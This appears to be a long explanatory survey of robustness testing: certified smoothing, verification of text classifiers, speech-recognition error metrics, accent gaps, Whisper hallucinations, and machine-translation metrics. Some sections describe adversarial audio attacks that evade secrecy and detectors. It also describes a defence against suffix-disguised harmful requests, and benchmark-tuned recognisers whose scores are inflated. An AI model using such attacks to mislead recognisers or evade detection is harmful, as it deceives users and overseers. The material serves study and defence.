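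With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, if all 1,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound solves $\underline{p}^{1000}=0.001$, which gives 0.9931 and a radius of $0.5\times2.46=1.23$. If only 990 agree, the bound is about 0.976 and the radius about 0.99. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample agree, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius 1.91, so 100 times as many copies increase the radius by only 55%.

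### A small radius in a large space

A radius of 1.91 covers any recolouring of a single pixel, but if the adversary changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture equally, each can move by only about 1.3 steps out of 255. Covering every change within the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of four steps would require a radius of about 6.1. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ moves a typical value by more than 100 steps, so the classifier must recognise very noisy pictures for the guarantee to cover even changes too small to see.

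More noise enlarges the radius for a given level of agreement but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Other noise distributions do not remove the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a wide class of noise drawn independently for each input value, the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

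Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy pictures, so researchers often use a diffusion model to remove the noise first. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoiser's output misleading. The table compares their method's certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of an earlier method by Carlini and colleagues.

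| $\ell_2$ radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, fine-tuned | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

These were the best published results at the time. They come from only 100 pictures, so each figure could be off by about nine percentage points. The larger radii also need more noise, and the model used for the last three columns labels only 68% of pictures correctly at radius zero, compared with 79% for the other model.

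### The cost of a vote

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, so the deployed system must also answer each query by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input, which is too slow for a car that has to brake. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by treating the network as linear near each input.

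In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single pass. They compare its predictions with real votes on held-out pictures and subtract a safety margin from every later prediction. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method saves as much computation as its preparation used.

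This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. In ordinary smoothing, the guarantee holds for any picture because the failure probability concerns only the noise, which the owner draws. The guarantee of Park and colleagues is an average over pictures from the same distribution as the held-out set. An adversary can search for the few pictures on which the second network is overconfident, and a shift in the inputs can make such pictures common.

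### Constant is not the same as correct

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people misread certificates. A certified radius guarantees that the label stays constant within it, but that label may be wrong. Even an image that an adversary has already altered can be certified. Cullen and colleagues also warn that published radii help attackers by showing them where not to search. They conclude that certificates may currently offer more "security theater than actual security".

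If the owner knows how far an adversary can alter a picture, a certified radius can show that the alteration did not change the label. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 0.8, and the adversary could have moved it by at most 0.5. The original then lies inside the certified region, so $g$ gives it the same label. The owner can conclude this without knowing whether an attack took place. Whether the label is correct still depends on the accuracy of $g$ on unaltered pictures, and the limit of 0.5 has to come from knowledge of the adversary.

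### How often does random noise cause an error?

The same noisy copies can support a different claim. If all 1,000 receive the correct label, the original classifier errs on fewer than 0.7% of such copies, again with a failure probability of 0.001. No smoothed classifier is needed. This is a statement about probabilistic robustness, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define for an input $x$ with correct label $y$ as

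$$PR(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where the random change $\delta$ stays within a distance $\gamma$. Their benchmark covers 229 models. The table shows three versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, each value moves at random by up to 0.03 or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Random, 0.03 | Random, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
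| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network withstands almost all small random changes and no deliberate attack.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", though it lowers clean accuracy. However, the two random columns count only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the change. As a share of all test pictures, the figures at 0.03 are about 93% for ordinary training and 84% for adversarial training. At 0.12, adversarial training does better, with 80% against 45%. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice for a camera with slight sensor noise and no adversary.

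A user can treat a high score as a forecast of the error rate under the kind of noise tested. The score gives no guarantee against an adversary, and the forecast fails if the real disturbance is of a different kind, such as fog.

### A trillion versions of one sentence

Text is discrete, so an adversary must replace whole words or characters, and the set of allowed versions is finite but enormous. If each word of a 20-word sentence has three acceptable synonyms, there are four choices per position and $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sentences. Testing them all at one millisecond each would take about 35 years.

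Interval bounds can cover all these versions together. Suppose a film-review classifier adds up one number per word and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. "Wonderful" adds 2.0, while its substitutes "great" and "fine" add 1.6 and 0.3. Adding the lowest number at each position gives the lowest total over all versions, which takes 80 look-ups instead of a trillion tests. In a neural network, each word is an embedding, a list of numbers. At every position, the verifier draws the smallest box around the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, then passes the boxes through the network with the interval arithmetic of the previous section. If the resulting lower bound on the score is positive, the score is positive for every listed sentence. The boxes also contain points that match no word, so the method may fail to prove a property that holds.

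In 2019, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds to train classifiers. On film reviews, their models kept 75% accuracy when an attack chose the word substitutions, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on reviews with random word substitutions. The same year, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied interval bounds to synonym substitutions and character changes. Both groups used networks far smaller than today's language models.

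*SAFER* (2020) avoids the dependence on size by adapting smoothing to words. Its classifier takes a vote over random synonym replacements. Two synonyms have largely the same set of possible replacements, so swapping one for the other changes the vote only a little. If the sets overlap by at least a fraction $q_i$ at position $i$, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

$$1-\prod_i q_i$$

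With an overlap of 99% at each of 20 positions, the limit is 18 percentage points, so a label that leads by more than 36 points is safe. With 95% overlap, the limit is 64 points, and no label is safe because it would have to lead by more than 128 points. For both methods, the guarantee covers only substitutions from the synonym list, not a reordered sentence or a dropped "not".

### The embedding gap

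A paraphrase can change every word at once, so nobody can list all the paraphrases of a sentence. Ladner and colleagues describe two sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition that illustrate this difficulty, each a network of about 4,000 parameters. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers.

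The benchmark builds each specification by taking a sentence, generating typing errors, word changes and paraphrases, and embedding them all. Verifiers then try to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere inside the smallest box around the embeddings. The best tools proved 418 of these properties and refuted the other 662.

Neither number directly measures how the system handles sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and the generated sentences occupy only a handful of points in it. A refutation is a point in the box that the network mislabels, but perhaps no sentence corresponds to that point. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, which should get a different label. Even when the proof succeeds for a box, a user's new paraphrase can fall outside it. Developers can estimate how often this happens by embedding paraphrases that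 were not used to draw the box, but this is again a test on samples. The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is thousands of times larger than the verified network.

### Guarantees for speech

Smoothing works on sound too, but the developer must decide where to add the noise. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that sorts one-second clips of speech into 12 classes. With noise added to the waveform, they certified 92% of the clips. At the highest noise level, the median certificate covers any added signal at least 66 decibels weaker than the recording, which means at most about one two-thousandth of its amplitude. The median radius was the largest that 10,000 samples can certify at that noise level, so heavier noise might have given a larger one.

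On environmental sounds, adding noise to a spectrogram (a map of energy by time and pitch) certified 68.4% of clips, while adding it to the waveform certified 65.5%. The higher rate does not make the spectrogram method stronger, because its guarantee covers changes to spectrogram values, which do not correspond to any simple limit on the sounds an adversary can play.

A transcript is harder to certify than a label because two good transcripts may differ by a word. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) reduces the problem to whether the transcript is within a set distance of a given sentence. If a large enough majority of noisy copies of the audio yield transcripts within that distance, then a majority still will after any change to the audio within an $\ell_2$ radius. If the distance allows one wrong word in ten, that error can still change the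 meaning, as when "fifty" replaces "fifteen".

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, certify a system that listens and talks at the same time. They add noise to the internal numbers that encode the user's voice, and an external judge sorts each spoken reply into one of a fixed set of classes. The class chosen by vote is guaranteed to stay the same as long as those numbers move by no more than a certified radius. With 1,000 samples and $\sigma=0.25$, that radius cannot exceed 0.616. They certified 47.0% of decisions at radius 0.5.

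The largest radius corresponds to changes about 26 decibels below the threshold of audibility, while the main attacks use changes up to that threshold. Against those attacks, the training method reduced an adversary's success rate at forcing a chosen reply from 91.7% to 8.3%. This reduction is an empirical measurement without a formal guarantee, and it applies to a different version of the system, which answers without a vote.

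### Can anyone prove something about free-form text?

For a system that writes its own answers, the usual specification would cover every wording of a question and require every answer to be true and harmless. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "every wording of a question", "true" or "harmless". A patient's question has hundreds of good answers, and a fluent answer can be wrong only in the dose it gives. Nobody can prove this particular property without those definitions, but some people wrongly infer that nothing can be proved about language models.

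Some narrower properties can still be guaranteed. If a program blocks every token that would break a required format, any finished answer will have that format, whatever the network computes. When the output is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a precise specification may exist, and a checker can then test each output against it without any proof about the model that produced it.

In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a defence that is guaranteed to catch certain disguised harmful requests. Suppose a filter recognises a harmful request, and an adversary appends up to 20 tokens to disguise it. The defence makes shortened versions of the text by deleting the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs the filter on the full text and every shortened version, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. One version is the original request, so the disguise must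 fail. The guarantee does not cover a request that the adversary rewords, and the defence may refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" because of its first five words.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) starts from one fixed prompt, follows only the most probable tokens at each step, and calculates the probability that the resulting text has a stated property. Keeping three tokens at each of ten steps gives 59,049 continuations. The result is exact for the continuations examined, but it does not apply to other wordings of the prompt or to the tokens left out.

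Even with a perfect specification, today's verifiers could not bound the outputs of a model with billions of parameters tightly enough to be useful. Smoothing avoids this problem, but for free-form answers it needs a judge to sort the text into classes, and the judge can be wrong. If the judge labels a spoken dialogue system's dangerous reply harmless, the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input audio will not change that label.

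## How is the robustness of speech recognition tested?

Researchers give a speech recogniser recordings with noise, unfamiliar accents or deliberate alterations, and compare its transcripts with references that people have written or checked. The usual score is the word error rate (WER). A program finds the smallest set of changes that turns the reference into the recogniser's transcript. If this set has $S$ substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted words, and the reference has $N$ words, then

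$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

For a whole test set, testers usually calculate the word error rate (WER) by dividing the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.

### What the word error rate leaves out

Word error rate (WER) counts all wrong words equally. If somebody says "turn off the oven now", the transcripts "turn of the oven now" and "turn on the oven now" each have one wrong word in five, a WER of 20%, even though the first is only a misspelling and the second could start a fire.

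WER also counts differences in format as errors. If the reference is "spend over £600" and the transcript is "spend over six hundred pounds", one substitution and two insertions give a WER of 100%. Testers therefore normalise both texts before scoring, usually by converting them to lower case, removing punctuation and writing numbers in one form. Published scores are comparable only if the testers used the same normalisation rules.

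The character error rate applies the same formula to letters and spaces. The reference about the oven has 21 characters, so transcribing "off" as "of" takes one deletion and gives an error rate of 4.8%, while "on" takes two changes and gives 9.5%. The dangerous transcript scores worse only because of spelling. A one-letter error can also reverse an instruction, as when "do not" becomes "do now".

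Other metrics are designed to score meaning. *HATS* (2026) describes SemDist, which turns each sentence into an embedding and measures how similar the two embeddings are, and BERTScore, which compares the sentences token by token. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) compared such metrics with people's judgements of English transcripts and found that WER agreed with people least and the best versions of SemDist agreed most. They recommend reporting the character error rate, supplemented by SemDist. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a similarity of 0.75 is hard to interpret, unlike an error rate of 20%. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) adds that researchers have done little to validate meaning-based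 metrics on speech affected by motor disorders.

A simpler measure is the share of sentences whose meaning the transcript fails to preserve. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) calls this the sentence-level semantic error rate and uses an automatic judge to compare each transcript with its reference twice, once in each order. If the reference is "turn off the oven now", a good judge would pass "turn of the oven now" and fail "turn on the oven now". When the transcript is an instruction to a machine, testers can also check whether the machine does the right thing.

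### Noise, echoes and other voices

As with images, testers usually alter clean examples with software. They state the strength of added noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with that of the noise, in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 0 dB they are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. To simulate reverberation, testers combine the recording with the echo pattern of a room, which they describe by the time an echo takes to fade by 60 dB. To simulate a telephone line, they remove the highest and lowest frequencies and compress the rest as a phone network would.

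Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested a voice assistant for bank customers under all these conditions. They recorded 90 people with Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British accents asking questions about their spending, and kept 2,919 recordings. The table shows the WER averaged over the recognisers they tested.

| Condition | What the software changes | Average WER |
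|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 6.0% |
| Reverberation | echoes that fade in 0.3 to 0.8 seconds | 9.8% |
| Noise | noise, music or babble, from 20 to −5 dB | 11.8% |
| Telephony | narrow frequency range, phone compression | 12.9% |
| Overlap | competing voices, from 20 to 5 dB | 20.0% |
| Combined | effects of device and compression together, with a quieter speaker | 28.6% |

A language model then turned each transcript into a request to the bank's software. A request counted as correct only if all five of its fields, such as the time period, matched the expected values. On clean audio, 78.1% of requests were correct. With the recogniser Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 80.7% were correct on clean audio and 73.7% on average over all six conditions. With Nemotron, a smaller recogniser that transcribes while the customer is still speaking, the figures were 75.1% and 64.6%. These averages include the clean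 recordings, so accuracy must fall further in the hardest conditions.

Recognisers with a lower WER generally led to more correct requests, with a correlation of −0.93. But in one test with competing voices, a version of Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 49.8% and 67% of the requests were still correct, because most of its errors were filler words. In other recordings, a single error made the request wrong. Recognisers often transcribed "sixty" as "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asked about the last 60 days would get a confident answer about the last 16. A transcript so garbled that the assistant gave no answer did less harm, because the customer knew to ask again.

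### Accents and speaking rate

The way a developer runs a speech recogniser can make it less accurate for some accents than others. When Haq and colleagues fed Qwen3-ASR one second of audio at a time, to imitate live use, its word error rate (WER) averaged over all conditions was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for the other groups. With whole recordings, the WER for Scottish speakers was 11.4%, similar to the rate for the other groups. A developer who tested only on whole recordings before deploying the model live would miss the problem.

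Speech recognition error rates often differ more between native and non-native speakers than between speakers from different regions. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 recognisers on clips from online videos. The ten best had word error rates of 4.4% to 7.0% on native English and 6.6% to 13.0% on English from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people speak it as a second language. The test has only ten clips for each of 23 accents, and the clips also differ in content and recording quality, so its ranking of individual accents would be unreliable.

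In the same study, the ten best recognisers had a WER of 2.6% to 4.0% with background music and 12.5% to 19.5% with background noise such as traffic or a crowd. All ten also made more errors on excited or laughing speech than on angry or frightened speech.

*PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested three speech recognisers on recordings of academic discussions played at 1.5 times normal speed. One of the recognisers was Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022.

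| Recogniser | Australian, normal | Australian, fast | Indian, normal | Indian, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 18.2% | 26.0% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 20.8% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 25.6% | 4.1% | 17.1% |

Speeding up the recordings removed most of the differences between the recognisers. CrisperWhisper's lead at normal speed may be partly an artefact, because Jin and colleagues made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output. They also recorded only one speaker per accent, so the table cannot separate the effect of an accent from that of one person's voice. Speeding up a recording also does not reproduce the way people slur and drop sounds when they talk fast.

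### Racial disparities

In the best-known audit of speech recognition, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested the systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews. All five systems made many more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers of similar age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to the extract in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents.

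The interviews with Black and white speakers came from different cities and research projects, so recording quality could have contributed to the gap. Koenecke and colleagues partly addressed another possible cause, differences in words and grammar, by comparing short phrases that speakers from both groups had worded identically. The gap remained, which suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation.

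The figures describe products from 2020 and may not match the error rates of current ones. However, *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, finds broad agreement that recognisers still fail these speakers disproportionately. In 2026 tests by Ayllon and colleagues, the gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.2 percentage points for ElevenLabs Scribe to 8.0 for AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. A buyer can therefore reduce such gaps considerably by choosing a different recogniser, but needs separate error rates for each group to make that choice.

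### Text that nobody spoke

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so $N$ is zero and WER is undefined. Testers instead count how often the recogniser outputs any text. Most speech benchmarks don't include such recordings.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of faint background noise without a voice. The model output words for 26 of them (61.9%) and at least a punctuation mark for all 42. It also output words for 97.0% of 600 music clips. The invented text is often fluent, such as "thank you for watching". Whisper produces a transcript one token at a time, using both the sound and the tokens already written. When the sound contains little evidence of words, it produces phrases that were common in its training data.

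Invented text also appears in transcripts of real speech. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, were affected more often.

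Published hallucination rates for the same model vary widely. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 95.2% of test clips from one collection of city sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, report 76.1% for the same collection, after Whisper's built-in filter had discarded clips it classified as silent. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recent recognisers from other developers also produced text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings.

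One remedy is to train the recogniser on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained this way and found that it had learned to write less, whether or not anyone was speaking. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it also recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

Zolkepli therefore collected 40,891 phrases that recognisers tend to invent and synthesised speech for many of them. Training on these recordings and the silent ones gave the recogniser examples of when to write "thank you for watching" and when to write nothing. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without a voice, the rate of invented words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%.

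Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reduce invented text without retraining Whisper. They compare its internal activations on noise clips for which it invents text with those for which it outputs nothing, find the few directions in which the two groups differ most, and remove the activations' components along those directions while Whisper runs. When they do this only for clips that Whisper already rates as likely to contain no speech, the rate of invented text on a set of environmental sounds falls from 44.3% to 8.4%. In their development tests, this raised WER on audiobook recordings from about 4.0% to 5.3% and wrongly discarded 1.9% of the speech clips. Applying the change to every clip reduced invented text further but discarded 9.7% of the speech. A dictation service could send doubtful clips to a person instead of deleting them.

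### Recognisers tuned to the test

A low WER on a public benchmark may also reflect familiarity with that benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models for this, mainly with VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings. It used three kinds of test in which the audio alone does not justify the benchmark's transcript.

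The first test relies on mistakes in the reference transcripts, such as when a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" and the reference has only "Mr President". A panel of four models flagged 1,113 such mistakes, and human annotations confirmed 93% of them. The six models with the lowest word error rates (WER), between 5.4% and 5.8%, each reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes, while every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

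Copying the mistakes in the reference transcripts improves a model's score. They affect about 3% of the reference words, so a model that reproduces 30% of the mistakes scores roughly 0.6 percentage points better than one that reproduces 10%, which is nearly the whole gap between the two groups. A model therefore has to copy some of the mistakes to score below 3% on VoxPopuli.

For the second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a spoken number and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. The top models recovered about 40% of the missing numbers. This result is weaker evidence of tuning, because several models did only slightly better on the public benchmarks than on new recordings of the same kind. The third test uses words with two spellings, such as "Mr" and "Mister". VoxPopuli always uses "Mr", while LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, always uses "Mister". Six of the 11 models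 switched spellings to match the benchmark significantly more often than chance would explain.

Further experiments showed that the models were responding to the sound of the VoxPopuli recordings. When a synthetic voice unlike those in VoxPopuli read the same sentences, many models copied far fewer of the mistakes. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip had the same effect on five models, while adding another VoxPopuli clip did not.

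These models can therefore transcribe the disputed words correctly, and do so elsewhere. Their scores are inflated, but the tests do not show that tuning has made them worse on other audio, or that anyone tuned them on purpose. The cause could instead be leaked test data, memorised training data or repeated selection of the version that scored best. Lebryk and colleagues recommend private test sets and recordings made after a model's training ended. A company choosing a speech recogniser can get both by transcribing a few hours of its own recent calls.

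### Attacks on audio

An adversary can add a signal to a recording so that people still hear the original words but the recogniser transcribes something else. The adversary may seek any wrong transcript (an untargeted attack) or a specific sentence (a targeted attack). Most researchers limit the added signal by setting a minimum signal-to-noise ratio or by using a model of human hearing, and they find the signal with the gradient methods described earlier for images.

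Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, studied an untargeted attack on secret recognisers that companies make by adapting a public model to their own data. The attacker downloads the public model, calculates a signal that makes it mistranscribe speech when added to the audio, and uses the same signal against the secret model without querying it. The added signal must be at least 27 dB weaker than the speech, or at most about one five-hundredth of its power. Secrecy gave little protection, as the attack raised the adapted models' WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, averaged over four models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

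Attacks can also affect some speakers more than others. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) attacked an older recogniser, Wav2Vec2-base, with added signals about 60 dB weaker than the speech. The WER gap between the best- and worst-recognised of seven accents grew from 21.3 to 31.8 percentage points when the attack targeted internal features that distinguish accents. An ordinary attack of the same strength widened the gap almost as much, to 29.7 points.

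Nafez and colleagues defend the adapted model by training it on alterations that fool the public model and on others that fool both models. This reduced the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, while WER on clean audio rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. They then considered an adversary who knows the defence and uses it to train a substitute for the secret model. In tests with three models in Polish and Portuguese, alterations that fooled the substitute produced a WER of 37% to 49% on the defended models, compared with 84% to 110% for the original attack on undefended versions of the same models. The defence therefore still helps against this adversary, but transcripts with this many errors are of little use.

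In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) defend a speech recogniser against targeted attacks by randomly choosing one of three number formats for its calculations on each recording. The formats round numbers differently, which hardly affects ordinary transcripts, but an alteration to the audio that depends on one format often fails in another. For one version of Whisper, attacks that always produced the attacker's exact sentence in the expected format succeeded only about half the time when the format was random.

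An adversary who knows about the defence can search for an alteration that works in all three formats, and every such attack succeeded. Pizarro and colleagues then combined the random formats with a detector that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token. The adversary could still evade detection, but had to add much more noise. In German recordings, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged over short stretches fell from between 17 and 19 dB to between −1 and 4 dB. A listener would easily notice that much noise, but the attack would still work on an automated telephone service, where nobody is listening.

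## How is the robustness of machine translation tested?

Testers have a system translate the same sentences twice, once as written and once with changes that should not affect the meaning, such as typing errors. They compare the quality of the two sets of translations. Translation quality is harder to score than speech recognition quality, because a sentence has many good translations and one may score lower only because it is worded differently.

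### Scoring without a single right answer

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, measures how many word sequences an output shares with a human reference translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ the length of the output in words and $r$ the length of the reference. Then

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

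The first factor penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference translation is "do not open the door while the machine is running", and one system outputs "do open the door while the machine is running". The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 9/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6. With a length penalty of 0.895, its BLEU is 0.80, which researchers usually write as 80. Another system outputs "never open the door while the machine is on", which is a good translation, but its shares are only 7/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and its BLEU is 65. The dangerous translation scores 15 points higher. Testers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out harmless differences in wording but does not increase the penalty for a missing "not".

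chrF compares sequences of one to six characters instead of words. It combines the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, and gives the latter more weight. This suits languages with many word endings, because a wrong ending costs a few characters and not a whole word. It does not help with the door: the dangerous translation scores 89 and the good one 72.

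Learned metrics are meant to score meaning. COMET is a neural network trained on people's scores for earlier translations. It turns the source, the output and the reference into embeddings and predicts the score a person would give. A variant, CometKiwi, needs no reference. More recently, researchers have prompted large language models to judge translations.

Under the MQM protocol (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), human annotators mark each faulty stretch of text, name the type of error and rate its severity. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual weights as one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. A translation would lose five points for the missing "not" and one for a slightly stiff phrase.

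### How far the metrics agree with people

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, checks metrics against human scores every year. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues did this for 16 language pairs. Language models acting as judges were best at telling which of two systems was better. On individual passages, however, chrF and two other simple reference-based metrics beat both the language models and the trained metrics, which surprised the organisers.

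For the October 2026 conference, WMT (2026) again asked entrants to predict a quality score for each pair of source and translation. The table shows some of the results for eight translation directions, as reprinted in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement with people.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Ranking systems | Comparing single translations |
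|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BLEU on word fragments | yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

This time the language model led in both columns, without using a reference translation. The organisers measured agreement on single translations differently in the two years, which may explain part of the change.

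The human scores are noisy. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the scores for a single translation averaged about 16 points. Experts then revised the scores to produce a standard. On average, individual annotators agreed with this standard only 54.7% of the time about which of two translations was better.

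Agreement between automatic metrics and human ratings also depends on the language and the kind of text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three systems on Fongbe, a language of Benin. People rated them 2.20, 1.05 and 1.03, but BERTScore put all three between 0.83 and 0.88. BLEU ranked the best system first but gave the other two 1.87 and 4.97, although people found them about equally poor. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that COMET and another learned metric agreed with people much better than BLEU did, even though their developers had not tuned them on Esperanto. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) found that BLEU's ranking of systems was almost unrelated to the human ranking on passages from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and that no metric reliably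 indicated whether an individual passage was well translated. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found moderate correlations with expert MQM scores on 60 translations of the ancient physician Galen, 0.60 for COMET and 0.75 for BERTScore, but BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.43 when only rank order was compared.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that nine metrics gave equally good translations different scores depending on the language. Ranking systems by their average score across languages can therefore put them in the wrong order.

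A developer can also exploit a metric. Some systems generate many candidate translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems, and said that the human ranking would replace it. Lavie and colleagues write that current metrics can still give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source.

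### Three measures of robustness

The commonest measure is the drop in quality. If $M$ is the metric, $f$ the system, $x$ a clean sentence, $x'$ its noisy version and $r$ a reference translation of $x$, the drop is

$$M(f(x),r)-M(f(x'),r)$$

Researchers often divide the drop in translation score by the score on clean input, because losing 5 points from 30 is worse than losing 5 from 80. Even then, a system that translates clean input badly can appear robust because its score has little room to fall.

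Consistency compares the two outputs, $M(f(x),f(x'))$, and needs no reference translation, so a tester can measure it on any text. But a system that makes the same mistake both times is perfectly consistent, and two good translations can differ in wording, which causes false alarms. He, Meister and Su (2020) avoided some of these false alarms by comparing grammatical structure. They replaced one word in a sentence with another of the same kind, such as "red" with "blue", and flagged translations whose structure changed. Starting from 200 sentences, they found 64 faulty translations by Google Translate and 70 by Microsoft's Bing, and about 70% of their top-ranked reports were real errors.

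The severe-error rate is the share of outputs with at least one major error. Suppose typing errors make a system drop the "not" from 20 of 1,000 safety instructions, and each omission lowers that output's score by 5 points. The average score falls by 0.1 points, too little to notice, while the severe-error rate rises by two percentage points. The severe-error rate is therefore the better measure for a manual or a medicine leaflet. It is also the most expensive to obtain, since it needs human annotators or an automatic judge that can recognise a major error.

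Noise in the source can also distort the evaluation, because COMET and CometKiwi take the source as input along with the translation. Suppose a typo turns "the ship leaves at six" into "the shop leaves at six", and the system correctly translates "ship". A metric given the altered source may score this translation lower than one about a shop. Even a non-word such as "shpi" changes the embedding of the source, so the score can change when the translation has not. Testers can prevent this by giving the metric the clean source when scoring translations of both the clean and the noisy text. Real social media posts have no clean source unless someone writes one.

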